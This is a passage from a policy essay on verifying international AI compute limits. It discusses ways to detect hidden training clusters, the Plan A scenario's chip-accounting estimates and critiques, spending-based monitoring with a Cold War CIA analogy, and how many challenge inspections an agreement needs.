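Electricity records could shorten the list of sites to check, because a training cluster runs almost constantly while offices use much less power at night. But many factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. A 2023 study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. In electricity records, a site of 100 H100-equivalents would be one small customer among millions.

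Getting power records requires the electricity company's cooperation, which is unlikely if the government itself is cheating. Aircraft can take closer pictures than satellites but need permission to enter the country's airspace. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little, because most of the data in a training run never leaves the building. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors could help confirm an underground site, but someone would have to place them nearby.

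Concealment would weaken all these methods. A state could generate its own electricity, put the cluster underground or place it inside an industrial plant that already produces a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide but can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. A site at the upper end of that range would threaten even a limit of 10^27 FLOP. Whistleblowers might help most with sites that large, because more people would know about them.

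### Plan A and the last 1%

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, is much more optimistic about finding chips. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

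*Introducing Plan A*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports a slightly lower estimate, that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips using the size of the largest data centres and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander writes as an insider, since he wrote some of the scenario's text and has recommended grants for verification technology.

Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. That may be consistent with Koopmanschap and Barten being unable to assign 22% of compute to a named company, since governments with access to sales records could learn much more than outside researchers. Smuggled chips are harder to track because their customer records are false or incomplete. Adding Epoch's central estimate of smuggled chips to China's legal stock gives about 1.8 million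 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the 98.5% figure would leave at most 27,000 unaudited. Even if China declared every legally acquired chip, inspectors would have to account for about 96% of the smuggled ones. China's government could perhaps find most of them, but the United States would then be relying on the honesty of the government it was checking.

The consequences of failing to find 1.5% of chips depend on what the agreement limits. Plan A lets monitored companies train increasingly capable models up to a rising ceiling, so a covert project would compete with rivals that had far more compute. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that a project with the missing 1.5% would take over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under a ban, legal projects would stop advancing while the covert one continued. If one country held 1.5% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, it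 could quickly break a strict limit, passing 10^24 FLOP in a little over two hours and 10^27 in just over three months.

Friedman disputes supporters' claim that the plan is "trustless", because each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. He points out that, by the project's own assessment, work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. The scenario nevertheless goes from early prototypes to nearly complete accounting in about three years. He also thinks Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would demand concessions before opening their parts of the supply chain.

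Friedman's criticism of the timetable seems stronger than his criticism of the word "trustless". No inspection system eliminates the need for trust, and several independent records of chip production would make a false declaration riskier. But 99% looks more like a target for a well-prepared agreement than something governments could achieve soon after signing.

### Checking spending instead

Inspectors could look for large payments instead of searching for the chips themselves. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $310 million, enough to attract attention if the payment crossed borders. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include financial intelligence. It could help investigators find smugglers and front companies, but it would be much less useful against a state laboratory that bought Chinese chips through a state bank, or against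 a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which might cost only $1 million.

Companies' published accounts rarely show how much they spend on AI. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from Nvidia's published revenue, then divides them among customers using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. But Amazon's capital spending also includes warehouses, and Google's includes data centres for chips it designs itself. For a secret government programme, neither the budget nor the suppliers' revenue would be public.

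The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) faced the same difficulty during the Cold War, since it could not rely on the published Soviet defence budget. It therefore counted Soviet divisions, ships, aircraft and missiles and estimated what each cost to build and operate. It added up these costs in dollars, to show what the same forces would have cost the United States, and in roubles, to show the burden on the Soviet economy.

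In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its rouble estimate of Soviet military spending, raising the estimated military share of Soviet output from about 6–8% to 11–13%, mainly because analysts had concluded that Soviet weapons cost far more roubles than they had assumed. The dollar estimate changed much less, because it applied American prices to nearly the same list of equipment.

An estimate of a rival's AI spending would have the same weakness. A thousand eight-chip B300 servers would cost about $550 million at American prices in November 2026, but at least $3 billion at the prices Chinese sellers were asking. An agency that had counted the servers would know roughly how much computing they could do, but could be wrong about the spending by a factor of five or more. Inspectors checking a limit on hardware spending would have to count the chips and then argue about prices, and the second step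 is unnecessary if the aim is to limit compute.

Spending on staff leaves inspectors even less to count. A hidden laboratory with 100 researchers earning $1 million a year each would spend $100 million a year on pay and might fit on one floor of an office building. Only two of the eight proposals call for monitoring where researchers work. Enforcing a limit that covered wages would require something like the access Formula One has to teams' payrolls and bank records, and a government could easily deny foreign inspectors that access.

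### Three inspections or seven

No combination of these methods can prove that a country has no hidden chips. Six of the eight proposals therefore allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. Governments have to agree on how many inspections they will accept.

In the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States demanded seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of a technical calculation.

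The difference between three and seven inspections mattered most if the inspectors already had a good idea where to look. Suppose one of 100 suspicious sites contains a forbidden cluster, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven have a 7% chance. If other evidence narrows the list to ten sites, the chances rise to 30% and 70%. For the test ban, seismographs could narrow the list by locating tremors that might have been explosions. An AI agreement would depend on satellites, power records and sources inside the country, all of which work much better for large sites than for small ones.

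Even with better evidence, War on the Rocks warns, opponents at home can point to any remaining uncertainty and demand more inspections. The parties would also need a way to decide whether suspicious evidence amounted to a violation. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for having no procedure to settle such disagreements between governments. In discussion of the essay, its author notes that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

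Governments would probably accept more doubt about compliance if a missed violation would harm them less. War on the Rocks considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare and monitor training runs above a certain size but would still allow those runs. If one side made an unexpected advance, the other could respond by continuing its own programme. Under a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, the side that complied would have given up that option, and the cluster it had failed to find might need only 80 chips.
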